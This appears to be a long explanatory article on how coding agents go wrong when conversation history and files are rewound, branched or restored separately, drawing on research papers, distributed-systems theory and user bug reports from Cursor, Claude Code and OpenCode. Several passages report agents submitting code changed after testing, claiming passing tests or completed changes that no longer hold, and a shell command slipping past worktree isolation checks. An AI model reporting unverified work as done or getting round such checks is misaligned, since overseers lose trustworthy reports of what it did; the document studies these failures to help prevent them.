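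An agent often finds out quickly that its beliefs about a file's content are stale. If it tries to replace "timeout = 60" with the edit tool and the rewind has removed that text, the edit fails and the agent has to read the file. Stale beliefs are riskier when the agent writes new code. Asked to add refunds, it may create refunds.py and import send_invoice from billing.py, even though the rewind removed that function. The agent can create the file without an error, and the import fails only when somebody runs the code.

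The user may also ask the agent to halve the timeout, meaning from 30 to 15. Because the conversation still shows a timeout of 60, the agent calculates that the new value should be 30. It then opens the file, finds 30, and may report that the change has already been made.

A stale belief about progress is harder to notice because no single line in a file contradicts it. If the user writes "carry on", the agent has no reason to redo turn 2. Git can reinforce the mistake if the user committed the project before turn 2. `git diff` now shows nothing, because the restored files match the commit, so an agent with a record of changing those files could conclude that the user has committed its work. The commit history would show otherwise, but only if the agent checked it.

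### A passing test for code that is gone

The stale test result is the most dangerous of these beliefs because it gives the agent a reason not to check. If its record has the wrong timeout, the agent may come across the right one as it works, but a record of 12 passing tests makes it more likely to merge or deploy. Rereading billing.py won't correct the belief because the file doesn't show which version passed. A reviewer who reads the log will also find a real test run with real output. The restored code might pass the same tests, but the run in c3 doesn't establish that.

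Wu and colleagues also describe an accident with the same structure as their malware example. An agent patches a security flaw, and its conversation records that the tests passed on the new code. A recovery then restores the file from before the patch but keeps that record. Because the conversation still shows that the tests passed, the agent may submit the flawed file as it is.

They explain the fault using a rule from distributed computing. A saved state is consistent if, for every event it reflects, it also reflects the earlier events in the saved components that caused it. Here, the patch causally precedes the test run. The conversation reflects the test run but the files don't reflect the patch, which breaks the rule. Rewinding only the conversation also breaks it, because the files then contain an edit whose request is missing from the conversation.

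Agents also submit untested code when nothing has been rewound. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which agents submitted incorrect code for engineering simulations. In 15 of them, according to the language models that classified the failures, the agent changed its code after testing and submitted the new version unchecked. One agent passed its tests, then changed how the program updated a material's permanent strain. The submitted version produced negative accumulated strain.

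Fourteen of the 15 cases came from the same harness. Before accepting a submission, the harness checked the exit code of the latest execution, but not whether that execution had used the submitted code. A check like this would also accept files that had been rewound to before the tested edit, as long as the last run before the rewind had succeeded.

A test result is safer to keep if it includes the version tested. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes recording each piece of evidence with its claim, artifact, version, verifier, result and time. An agent could then close work only if every required claim had a passing record for the current version. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also ties the verdict to the verifier's version and the environment where it ran.

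Under such a rule, the 12 passes in the example would carry a hash of the files in w2. The restored files have a different hash, so the harness would require another run. If the agent later repeated exactly the same edits, the hash would match and the old result would count again, as long as the tests and the environment hadn't changed.

Comparing versions can also show which results still apply. *EA-Graph* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can tell which verified claims still hold after the underlying code changes, points out that an agent with access to the earlier version can compare the two, so it doesn't need a memory of what it verified. In the example, however, if nobody committed the edits from turn 2, Git has no copy of the tested version to compare with the restored files.

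### What users have reported

In *Give The Agent Context About Reversions (undos)*, a Cursor user described reverting the agent's changes and then asking for a different approach. Cursor hadn't told the agent about the revert, so the agent tried to undo the changes itself. Its edits failed because the files no longer contained the text they were meant to replace. The user was tired of explaining this each time and asked Cursor to tell the agent about reverts.

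A failed edit does little harm. But if the agent tries to undo its work with `git checkout billing.py`, the command succeeds and discards every uncommitted change in that file. These could include edits the user made before turn 2 and wanted to keep.

Other users complained that the agent still had information about changes they had reverted. In *Turn revert is "leaking" reverted changes into turn!*, a user of a December 2025 version of Cursor reverted a turn to reword the request. The agent then mentioned a test-driven structure that had come up only in the reverted turn. When the user asked where this came from, the agent pointed to a list of attached changes, which showed the removal of the steps it had added. The company called this a known issue and confirmed that information from reverted changes could reach later turns through the attached files.

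In *How to disable 'Recent Changes' in agent context?*, another user wrote that the agent would notice the reverted changes, announce that it was restoring the functionality, and write the same wrong code again. The agent in the "leaking" thread instead took the removed lines as a sign that the user didn't want the test-driven approach, and adjusted. Both readings are possible because a list of removed lines doesn't include the reason for the removal.

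Google has received similar reports. In *Restore Checkpoint in App Builder*, a user wrote that restoring a checkpoint left the later instructions in the context, so the AI "thinks all the changes persist", and asked Google to trim the chat to the same point as the files. A second user had repeatedly restored checkpoints, hoping for a better result, before realising that the conversation wasn't going back. The user had expected fresh starts, but each attempt began with a record of the earlier failures.

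*When reverting to a previous version, clearing the context history* describes a user who discarded a bad change and found that the abandoned instructions still influenced later answers. Asking the model to "forget the previous instruction" didn't help.

It isn't clear whether Cursor or Google has fixed these problems. In the "leaking" thread, Cursor said its team was improving how reverts handle context, but it didn't announce a fix there. In *Cursor agent chat history polluted by prior branches*, user174 reported that a file added to a chat could stay in the agent's context after a revert had removed it, and Cursor couldn't reproduce this. In *Revert no longer works*, Cursor promised to tell users when the fix for reverts that failed to restore files had "fully shipped". Neither Google thread mentions a fix. Either company may have released a fix without posting about it on the forum.

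### Reasons to keep the conversation

Many users choose a files-only rewind because they want the agent to remember the failed attempt. The conversation may contain the error that ruled out a library, or an hour of explanation about what the user wants. In the example, it also correctly records the migration and the email. A joint rewind to turn 1 would remove that record, and the agent might then repeat both.

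The drawback is that the conversation also keeps the agent's mistakes. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that abandoned actions and conclusions may interfere with later decisions. Their agents completed 65.9% of tasks when only the files went back, against 87.8% with the full system, which rewound both and added a summary of the failed attempt. One Cursor user wrote in *Context"@" not working when re-prompt previous step in one session* that the main reason to return to a checkpoint is to remove "polluted context", and that rewording the original request is better than arguing with the model about a bad answer.

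### Ignoring a turn and removing it

A user who has restored only the files can tell the agent to ignore turn 2, but the turn stays in the history, which the harness sends again with every request. The model still receives the edits, the new function name and the 12 passing tests, and has to work out which later statements depended on them. If the harness removes the turn, later requests no longer include that material.

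In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how well models manage this. They told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. In some cases, the same candidate had both priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the priority and asked again. The answer should have stayed the same, but average accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. When the answer should have changed, the models were right 93.1% of the time.

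The models often threw out a correct conclusion along with one of the reasons for it. Similarly, an agent told to ignore turn 2 might stop relying on the timeout of 30, even though it read that value in turn 1 and the value is correct again. Brief reasoning before the answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Asking models to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding an average of 3.2 points across four tasks in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

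Instructions to forget don't work well either. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 named items and asked for the latest value of each. As the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. Most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced, and telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier values made little difference.

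This experiment probably overstates the problem for a single rewind, since the larger models had perfect accuracy when there were few updates. It is more relevant when someone restores the files many times and leaves every abandoned version in the conversation. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, earlier values interfered with later ones more than the reverse. This tendency might help after a files-only rewind, because the earlier value is correct again.

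Liu and colleagues came closest to comparing the two approaches directly. When the harness alerted the agent that a file had changed, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 26 of the 40 questions correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 31, and GLM 5.2 answered 23. Each model answered six to eight more questions correctly than it did without an alert. The researchers' own system, Concord, either corrected the stale text in the context or removed it and made the agent read the file again. With Concord, each model answered all 40 questions correctly.

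The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. Concord's advantage therefore came from supplying the current text as well as removing the old text.

Concord corrects what the agent read, but not the summaries, plans and decisions the agent based on it. If the agent ended turn 2 by writing that the rename was finished and all the tests passed, that message would stay in the conversation even after Concord corrected every file the agent had read.

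## What happens when the conversation branches but the files do not?

In many chat programs, editing an earlier message doesn't delete the messages that came after it. Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat* explains that an edit creates a branch, and that users can still go back to their original wording and the first response. The history then forms a tree. In Cloudflare's session store for agent developers, each message can have a parent, and a second reply to the same parent starts a branch. The program rebuilds a single conversation by following the path to the final message the user chose.

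OpenAI added a branching command to ChatGPT in September 2025 (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade*). People had already been branching by hand. *Conversations in Space* (2026) found that users kept several chats and browser tabs open and copied text between them.

When a conversation is only text, nothing done in one branch can affect another. The coding agent Pi, for example, sends the model only the active branch, according to Pi's *Sessions and Context*. Once an agent can edit files, the branches still have separate histories, but they share one workspace.

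### Two histories and one settings file

Suppose the user in the example session has finished turn 2 on branch A, so the timeout is 60 and send_bill is now send_invoice. The user then returns to the end of turn 1 and asks for a timeout of 45 instead, which starts branch B. After a failed edit, the agent rereads the file, finds 60 and changes it to 45. Later the user goes back to branch A.

| Moment | Active branch | Timeout in its history | Timeout in the file |
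|---|---|---|---|
| End of turn 1 | Not yet split | 30 | 30 |
| After the edit in A | A | 60 | 60 |
| User returns to turn 1 | B | 30 | 60 |
| After the edit in B | B | 45 | 45 |
| User returns to A | A | 60 | 45 |

Neither history contains the other branch's edit. Branch B has a record of reading 60, but not of where that value came from.

Branch B began with the same mismatch that a conversation-only rewind causes. But here branch A still exists, and it went out of date while the user was working elsewhere. Each switch between branches can bring the mismatch back. If two branches have set the same value differently, the file can match at most one of them at a time.

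Shared files also make comparisons between branches unreliable. If the agent runs the tests in branch B, it runs them on code that includes the rename from branch A, so a pass is weak evidence that branch B's changes would work by themselves. *Fork a Conversation*, from the documentation for the open-source agent platform OpenHands, recommends forks for A/B testing, in which a developer changes one variable and compares the outcomes. But it also lists the workspace as "Shared (same working directory)". If the two variants edit files and run one after the other, the second starts with the first one's edits. If they run at the same time, one may test code that the other has only half changed.

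### Fork commands in Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code's /branch command copies the conversation and switches the user into the copy, leaving the original available. Resuming a session with --fork-session makes the same kind of copy in a new process. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that permissions granted for the session carry over to a copy made with /branch but not to one made with --fork-session.

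These commands don't copy any files. Anthropic warns in its SDK documentation that "forking branches the conversation history, not the filesystem". In its example, an agent has analysed a login module, and the user forks the session to explore two login methods, OAuth2 in the fork and JWT in the original. If both sessions then edit the module in the same directory, each will find changes that its own history doesn't record.

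In the Claude Code extension for VS Code, users can fork the conversation and either keep all code changes or rewind the code. Rewinding the code gives branch B a good start, because its conversation and tracked files both date from the end of turn 1, but it also removes branch A's edits from the disk. A user who later returns to branch A is in the same position as someone who rewound only the files. The user can recover branch A's work if it was committed to Git before the fork.

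Cursor calls its version Duplicate Chat. In the forum thread *New Feature*, the company said that the original chat stays unchanged and each branch has its own history. In *Can we Fork Chats pls*, one user asked for a choice between forking only the response and forking both the response and the code.

For a time, even the conversation histories weren't separate. A user of February 2026 versions reported in *"Duplicate chat" is leaking entire conversation* that the new chat displayed messages only up to the chosen point, but the agent could answer questions about later ones. The company confirmed that the model was receiving the full conversation. It thought a newer version had fixed this, but the user found the bug there too. The user was worried because people fork at a chosen point precisely to keep something from the agent. In the example, the agent in branch B would have known about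 the timeout of 60, which was accurate for the file, but it would also have had the earlier approach in its context when the user wanted a fresh attempt.

### Undo in one branch can erase another's work

When branches or agents share files, the result of restoring saved copies depends on the order in which the user undoes things.

In the example, the copy saved before branch A's edit contains 30, and the copy saved before branch B's edit contains 60. Undoing B and then A returns the file to 60 and then to 30, as the user would expect. Undoing A first restores 30, which erases the 45 from branch B. If the user then undoes B as well, the file goes back to 60, the value from branch A, even though the user has undone both edits.

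Interference was more direct in Cursor 2.0, which introduced a feature for running several agents. *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent* describes a user who had two agents working on different documents. When the user undid one agent's changes, the changes of all active agents disappeared. The company called it a critical regression and suggested updating. This is the opposite of the subagent problem described earlier, in which Cursor restored too little.

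In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, an undo could damage files that the session had never touched. The contributor ryanwyler (2026) gave steps to reproduce the problem in *reverting in a session can wipe out other files that have changed*. A user runs OpenCode in a project's backend folder, later edits server.go there by hand, and then starts a session in the frontend folder. In the frontend session, the user reverts a change and then clicks "Undo Revert". OpenCode then overwrites server.go with its old version, which could be weeks old.

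Two changes to OpenCode together caused this. In July 2025, its developers changed restores to write back every file in the snapshot index, the list of saved file versions. In September, they made all sessions in a project share one index. A session in the frontend folder updated only that folder's entries, so the index still held the old server.go. The original design kept separate snapshots for each session and didn't have the problem.

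ryanwyler proposed restoring only files in the session's own directory, but closed the pull request unmerged in February 2026, intending to resubmit it from another copy of the repository. OpenCode's *Snapshots* describes a rule that is narrower still. A rollback restores only the files that the session's own later steps changed, within its active directory. That rule would leave server.go alone.

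OpenCode warns that a rollback can overwrite newer edits, which can happen when two branches edit the same file. Two agents running at once in one directory could cause another problem, because OpenCode works out what a step changed by comparing snapshots from before and after it. If another agent edits a file between the snapshots, the comparison would include that edit, and rolling back the step could remove it.

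### Giving each branch its own files

The usual remedy for a project in Git is a worktree, a second working directory with its own files and Git branch, attached to the same repository. Claude Code can start a session in a new worktree. It also blocks background sessions from editing the main directory until they move into a worktree, though a setting turns this off. Since /fork normally copies the conversation into a background session, the copy should edit separate files. With /branch, the user stays in the same directory.

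Giving a forked session its own files doesn't guarantee that they match its conversation. By default, Claude Code creates a worktree from the main branch on the remote server, so the worktree lacks any local work the user hasn't pushed. If the user forks the example session after turn 2 and the copy moves into such a worktree, the timeout is 60 in its conversation history but 30 in its file. A setting makes new worktrees start from the latest local commit instead, but a new Git worktree never includes uncommitted edits, so the user has to commit the edit from turn 2 and change the setting before forking.

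Anthropic explains that a session resumed with `--fork-session` starts in the directory where the user launched it, even if the original session was working in a worktree. A fork launched from the main directory could therefore have a record of the files in the worktree while it edits different versions in the main directory.

Claude Code also tries to stop an isolated session from changing the main directory. It blocks its edit tools from writing there, and it blocks shell commands that run there or point Git at that directory. But these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so `cp` can still copy a file from the worktree into the main directory.

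Some products copy the whole machine. Runable gives each branched chat the conversation up to the chosen message and "a fresh clone of the sandbox". The clone has to match the sandbox as it was at that message. If the conversation ends at turn 1 but the clone was made after turn 2, the files and the conversation still won't match. A proposed extension to the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting editors to agents, would let an editor specify the fork's working directory. The editor could prepare a copy of the files before forking, although an agent may refuse a directory that differs from the original.

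In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) propose making branches a feature of the operating system. They built a file system called BranchFS, in which a new branch starts with no files of its own. When an agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies it into a private layer for that branch. To read a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's layer, then in the layers of any parent branches, and finally in the original directory. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker so that the original doesn't reappear. It also captures changes to files that Git is set to ignore, such as installed packages and build output. Creating a branch takes less than a thousandth of a second.

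The original directory is read-only while branches exist. When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies its changes to the original and invalidates the other branches, because they started from files that are no longer current. If branches A and B both start from the end of turn 1 and branch B commits first, the timeout is 45 and branch A can't commit.

This determines which files survive, but BranchFS doesn't manage conversations. Branch A's history still contains the timeout of 60 and the passing tests, so the harness should either close that conversation or tell the agent that its changes were discarded.

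### Databases, ports and accounts

All of these methods separate the project files, but they differ in what else they separate.

| | Git worktree | Copied sandbox | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages and ignored files | Absent until somebody installs or copies them | Copied | Separate if inside the branched directory |
| Running programs | On the same machine | Separate | On the same machine |
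| Network ports | Shared | Separate | Shared |
| Database server | Shared | Separate if it runs inside the sandbox | Shared |
| Payment, email and other accounts | Shared | Shared | Shared |

A new worktree lacks files that Git ignores, such as .env, where many projects keep passwords and the database address. Anthropic lets users list ignored files for Claude Code to copy into every new worktree. This saves setting up each one by hand, but all the branches may then connect to the same database. If the agent in branch A runs the migration, tests in branch B can start failing because of a change found in neither branch B's files nor its history.

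A shared port can instead produce a misleading success. Suppose branch A's copy of the web service is already running on port 8000. Branch B's copy can't start on the same port, but tests that send requests there still get responses from branch A's code. If those tests pass, branch B's history will contain a success that has nothing to do with branch B's files. Giving each branch its own port and test database avoids both problems.

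Wang and Zheng also propose a system call, branch(), that would stop a losing branch's programs and keep branches from interfering with each other's processes, but they hadn't yet implemented it. Discarding a branch in their prototype doesn't undo network requests or messages to other programs, so they suggest holding these back until the branch commits.

Keeping many copies can also make it hard for users to find their work. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he had lost a whole feature and couldn't find which branch, worktree or cloud machine contained it. It had been in a temporary folder that disappeared when his computer crashed. The code was still in Claude Code's session logs, so the agent could recover it.

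### Merging the files does not merge the conversations

After working in separate worktrees, the user may want the rename from branch A and the timeout from branch B. When the branches are merged, Git compares both versions with their common ancestor. Only branch A changed the function name, so Git keeps the new name. Both branches changed the timeout, so Git reports a conflict and the user picks branch B's value, 45.

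The merged files match neither conversation. Branch A's history has a timeout of 60, and branch B's has the old function name. Each history may include a passing test run, but nobody has tested the merged files. If branch B added a file that calls send_bill, Git would merge it without reporting a conflict, and the call would fail because branch A renamed the function.

Wang and Zheng avoid this by allowing only one branch to win, which loses whatever was useful in the others. They leave merging to future work, and their plans for it concern the files.

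Conversations are harder to merge because a message records something that happened in a particular workspace. "The timeout is 60" and "the timeout is 45" were both true where the agent recorded them, but a merged history doesn't show which is true now. Claude Code can produce such a mixture by accident. Anthropic says that if a user resumes the same session in two terminals without forking, the messages from both are interleaved in one transcript.

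*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) describes a tool that lets the developer choose which messages to carry from one branch to another. In its example, the developer explores two database products in separate branches, then injects chosen messages from each into the main conversation. This suits advice and analysis, which remain useful in any branch, but injecting a test result would not bring over the code that was tested.

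Pi can summarise a branch when the user leaves it and attach the summary to the branch the user enters. If the branches share a workspace, the agent in branch B could learn from the summary that the timeout is already 60 and the function has a new name. If each branch has its own worktree, the same summary would describe edits that aren't in branch B's files, so it needs to identify the workspace it refers to. After a merge, the user can continue in either conversation, provided they use the next message to list what came from the other branch and ask the agent to reread the files and rerun the tests.

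## If both are restored, is the agent's view of the world true again?

Rewinding only the conversation or only the files causes trouble because it leaves them at different points in time. Rewinding both to the same checkpoint makes them agree again, but the conversation may still be wrong about things outside the files. Databases, colleagues, deadlines and approvals can all change after the checkpoint, and the rewind doesn't change them back.

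### When saved parts fit together

In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport (1985) studied a version of this problem for processes that run at the same time and communicate only by sending messages. Each process can record its own state, but without a shared clock they can't all do it at the same instant. Chandy and Lamport compare the processes to photographers who each capture part of a sky full of migrating birds and then have to combine their photos into one meaningful picture.

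In their simplest example, two processes, p and q, pass a single token back and forth. Suppose p records its state while it has the token and then sends the token to q. If the messages in transit are recorded next, the combined record contains two tokens, one at p and one on its way to q. If they are recorded before p sends the token, and p records its state afterward, the record may contain no token. Each part was accurate when it was recorded, but the system could never have been in the combined state.

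*Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems* (Babaoğlu and Marzullo, 1993) gives an exact version of the earlier rule that a saved state can't contain an effect without its cause. An event e′ causally precedes an event e if both happened in the same process and e′ came first, if e′ is the sending of a message and e is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from e′ to e. A cut consists of each process's events up to some point. It is consistent if it contains every event that causally precedes any event in it.

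The rule applies to an agent if we treat the conversation and the world as two processes. A tool call is a message from the conversation to the world, and a tool result is a message back. The pair (c3, w1) is inconsistent because it contains the test results without the edits that led to them. The pair (c1, w1) is consistent because the conversation contains the result of reading the settings file, and the world includes everything that led to that result.

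The parts of a consistent state need not have existed at the same moment. Chandy and Lamport's method can record a combined state that never occurred, but they prove that it could have occurred between the start and end of the recording. Suppose one subagent renames a function, and then another, with no information about the rename, fixes a typo in the project's README. A checkpoint with the corrected README and the old function name captures a state that never existed during the session. It is still consistent, because neither edit influenced the other and the second subagent could have finished first.

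Problems arise when each part saves its state on its own schedule. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains that if a process goes back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must also go back to a point before the message arrived. This cancels any messages the receiver has sent since, which may force other processes back too. In the worst case, this "domino effect" returns everything to the beginning despite the saved checkpoints.

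Something similar can happen when a harness saves the conversation after every message but a developer snapshots the sandbox only occasionally. If the sandbox crashes after turn 3 and the newest snapshot is from turn 1, the matching conversation is c1, even though the harness also has c2 and c3. If a second agent had already updated its own project to use the new function name, that work would have to be rolled back too.

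Chandy and Lamport avoid this by coordinating the recordings. After a process records its state, it sends a marker to each process it communicates with before sending any further messages. A process that receives a marker must record its own state, if it hasn't already, before it accepts any later message from that sender. Its recorded state therefore can't include a message that the sender sent after recording its own state.

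An agent that does one thing at a time can save between tool calls. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this during agent training. The system treats a checkpoint as ready only after it has captured the files and running programs as they were at the end of the same action and linked them to the matching conversation. It tries to do this while the model is generating its next response, because the agent starts no new action then.

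Belayer's guarantee depends on a sandbox that prevents the agent from changing anything outside it. If the agent can write to a remote service, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Does a mismatch affect the agent's work?

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, varied an agent's record and its world separately. They paused an agent in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday applications, just after it had changed a database. They then chose whether the agent's record showed that the change had succeeded or failed, and whether the database actually contained the change. A model took over and tried to finish the task.

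| | Record reports failure | Record reports success |
|---|---|---|
| **Change missing from the database** | 45% of tasks completed | 28% |
| **Change present in the database** | 38% | 49% |

These averages are for two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The same report of success helped when the change was present and did harm when it was missing, as it is after a files-only rewind. Whether the report was true may not explain the whole difference, because the failure message also told the agent explicitly that no data had changed.

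### What a rewind combines

Wu and colleagues extend the theory to rewinds with a model that divides an agent system into parts, such as the conversation, the workspace, a subagent and a running program. A checkpoint covers some of these parts. Suppose it dates from time t₁ and the rewind happens later, at t₂. The agent then continues from a combination of three things:

- the covered parts, as they were at t₁
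- the uncovered parts, in whatever state they are in after the rewind
- the outside world, as it is at t₂

Covering more parts shortens the second item, but even a checkpoint of the whole agent system leaves the third.

Suppose the agent in the example session also started the web service in turn 2 to try the new timeout. After turn 3, the user rewinds the conversation and the files to the end of turn 1. The file and the conversation now both have a timeout of 30, but the service loaded 60 when it started and will keep using 60 until somebody restarts it. As before, the rewind doesn't affect the database or the email, because they are outside the conversation and the files.

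Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which a rewind can go wrong, all of which occurred in their tests of existing frameworks.

A checkpoint can leave out internal state that the agent needs. In one example, an agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that describes how to install a piece of software, and the framework saves the result of the check. The manifest is in a temporary workspace that the checkpoint doesn't cover. After a crash, the workspace is restored from its original template, and the agent may deploy a manifest that nobody has checked.

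Saved states can also be inconsistent with each other, as in (c3, w1). If a harness saves a to-do list after the agent has ticked off a rename, but restores it with files from before the rename, the agent may skip work it still needs to do.

The outside world can change after the checkpoint. Suppose an agent saves a list of current employees who should receive confidential documents, and one of those employees then leaves the company. A rewind brings back the old list, and the agent may send the next documents to a former employee.

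When the agent repeats steps after a rewind, the results can differ. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that runs a random sample of tests before releasing software. The sample finds a defect, but the agent fails before saving the result. After the rewind, a new sample misses the defect and the agent releases the software. Each further rewind would add another chance of missing the defect.

Elnozahy and colleagues describe older systems that log every unpredictable event so that a replay reproduces the same outcomes. For an agent, these events include the model's responses and anything received from a network. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, treats restoring a checkpoint and replaying a run as separate operations because a command that depends on the network may give a different result the second time.

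Documentation can be wrong about which steps will run again. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) found that, contrary to its documentation, CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps that had external effects when it resumed. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat finished tasks after a pause for human input, but it did repeat recorded work after a crash.

Finally, a rewind can remove the record of an external effect. In Wu and colleagues' example, an agent requests a new credential for a cloud service but fails before saving the credential's identifier. After the rewind, it requests another and manages only that one, so the original stays active and nobody keeps track of it. An agent can repeat payments and emails for the same reason.

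The table applies all five to the example session, after a rewind from turn 3 to the end of turn 1.

| Failure | Example | Does a joint rewind of conversation and files prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The running service still uses a timeout of 60 | Only if the checkpoint also covers running programs |
| Inconsistent saved states | The conversation has 12 passing tests for code that is gone | Yes |
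| Changed outside world | The customer no longer wants the change | No |
| Different behaviour on replay | The agent chooses another function name, but a colleague already uses send_invoice | No |
| Forgotten external effects | The migration and the email are missing from the conversation | No |

### Testing old beliefs against the present

Wu and colleagues describe changes in the outside world with a compatibility test, Γ(s, W), which equals 1 if the judgments and assumptions in a saved state s still hold in the outside world W, and 0 if they don't. The value is 1 when the harness saves the checkpoint. A rewind restores s but not the earlier W, so the test has to use the world as it is at the time of the rewind. The list of employees passes on the day the agent saves it, but once somebody on it has left, even a perfect copy of the list fails.

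Γ defines what a restored state should satisfy, but it isn't a procedure a harness can run. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism in the systems they reviewed for rechecking all of a checkpoint's outside dependencies after a restore. An agent can easily check some beliefs by rereading a file, inspecting the structure of a database or looking up an employee in a directory. For other beliefs, there is no record to consult. If a manager approved the migration by phone and later had second thoughts, the agent can find out only by asking the manager.

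A rewind can also conflict with work already based on the old result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes some meeting times, chooses one and sends invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The framework can rewind and repeat the search for meeting times, but the new list may not include the time in the invitations.

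DART does not rewind a single step if a later, completed step has used its output. It reruns the whole task instead, which Yang and colleagues describe as always safe. That claim seems too strong for their own example, because the three people have already received the invitations. A rerun would have to find and cancel those invitations. Otherwise, it could send a second set for a different time.

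### Words that change their meaning

Some statements go out of date because of how the agent worded them. Suppose an agent writes at 3 a.m., "Traffic is low now, so I can run the migration." If somebody restores that conversation at noon, "now" refers to a different time.

Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases that depended on outside context in this way across 1,735 task runs on five frameworks, an average of less than one per run. The most common were "now" (222), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83). Others included "earlier", "previous run" and "here". The count doesn't measure how many of the phrases led to a mistake.

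They recommend that saved state refer to specific times, versions and objects. "Traffic was 12 requests a minute at 03:10 on 4 December" remains true after any rewind, but "traffic is low now" may not. The agent still has to measure the traffic again, but it can see from the date that the old figure may be outdated. That may not be enough, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often misjudged when to call a tool again even when they had timestamps.

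Models also have trouble with outdated information even when the context includes evidence of the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which something an assistant remembered about a user is no longer true. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question and struggled to recognise when one change made related memories invalid. The scenarios concerned everyday personal facts and involved no rewinds. An agent resuming from a checkpoint may do worse, because its context can lack any sign that something has changed.

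### Consistency, currency and validity

A restored state is consistent if its parts agree with each other, current if it matches the world as it is now, and valid if its plan is worth resuming. Restoring the conversation and files to the same point can make the state consistent, but whether it is current and valid must be checked separately.

Babaoğlu and Marzullo distinguish obsolete states from inconsistent ones. They point out that collecting information from processes more often makes it more current, but doesn't guarantee that the pieces are consistent with each other.

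Improving consistency can make the agent's record less current. Moving from (c3, w1) to (c1, w1) removes the stale test results, but it also removes the correct record of the migration and the email, so the user has to tell the agent about them again.

A state can be consistent and current and still be a bad place to resume. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that edits a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version. The agent then tries another edit and saves it as checkpoint B, which fails a required check. Later a tool call fails and the agent has to recover. Restoring B could give it a document and a conversation that match each other and the outside world, but the agent would be continuing from a rejected draft.

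Zhang and Liu therefore distinguish the latest stored checkpoint, here B, from the latest eligible one, here A. The latest eligible checkpoint is the newest one that the evidence and the rules still support. A may lose its eligibility if its approval expires before the agent needs to recover. Eligibility also doesn't determine what the agent may do next. If the failed tool call might already have changed something outside, the rules may forbid retrying it even from A.

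An experiment tested this distinction by comparing a system that always restored the newest checkpoint with one that restored the newest eligible checkpoint. In all 20 pairs of runs, which used documents written by a model, the newest checkpoint contained a rejected draft. The first system restored that draft every time, while the second restored the approved version. Both systems restored the files exactly, and both always ended with an acceptable document because a model repaired whatever was wrong.

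Checking only the final document would therefore have missed the bad starting point. But because the results were equal, the experiment doesn't show that starting from an approved version leads to better documents. The starting version would matter more if the agent could send the rejected draft to a customer before repairing it.

Another of their experiments varied the conditions at the moment of failure. In some cases the agent was allowed to continue. In others, all the supporting evidence had expired, or an unresolved external effect ruled out every way of continuing. The system made the correct decision in all 36 runs. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and the facts, so the result shows that software can enforce such decisions, but not that an agent can work out for itself whether an old approval still applies.

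A checkpoint saved without checking the work can preserve a mistake in both the conversation and the world. Pakhomov and colleagues found such mistakes in AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents look up values and enter them in a grid. Agents declared 1,074 attempts finished, but in 393 of them the grid contained a wrong value that also appeared in the agent's record of what it had entered. Rewinding both the conversation and the grid to one of those points would restore a matching record and grid, both containing the wrong value.

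When the researchers changed an agent's history to show that it had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of remaining values that models got right fell from 50% to 44%. When they instead left the history alone and added a truthful note about the error that gave the correct value, models got 66% right, compared with 51% for a note that contained no useful information.

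## What happens to payments, messages and other effects outside the machine?

The migration and the email in the example session are external effects, meaning changes outside the recovery boundary that survive every kind of rewind.

### The output commit problem

Engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has dispensed. They model the outside world as a process that exchanges messages with the system but can't roll back. Before sending that process any output, the system must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sends the output, despite any later failure. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

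A system can ensure that a crash never returns it to a point before an output, although this doesn't make the output reversible. For example, a bank can save a withdrawal before the cash machine pays out, so that the account still shows it after a crash. A system can also log unpredictable events instead of saving a full checkpoint before every output. Either way, it has to finish saving before it releases the output.

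Some agent harnesses save their state too late to record a payment that has already gone through. Wu and colleagues built a LangGraph workflow that submitted a payment and fetched the receipt in the same node. LangGraph saves its state only after a node finishes. When the receipt request failed, the newest checkpoint still showed the payment as approved but not yet made, so LangGraph ran the node again and paid a second time under the same approval.

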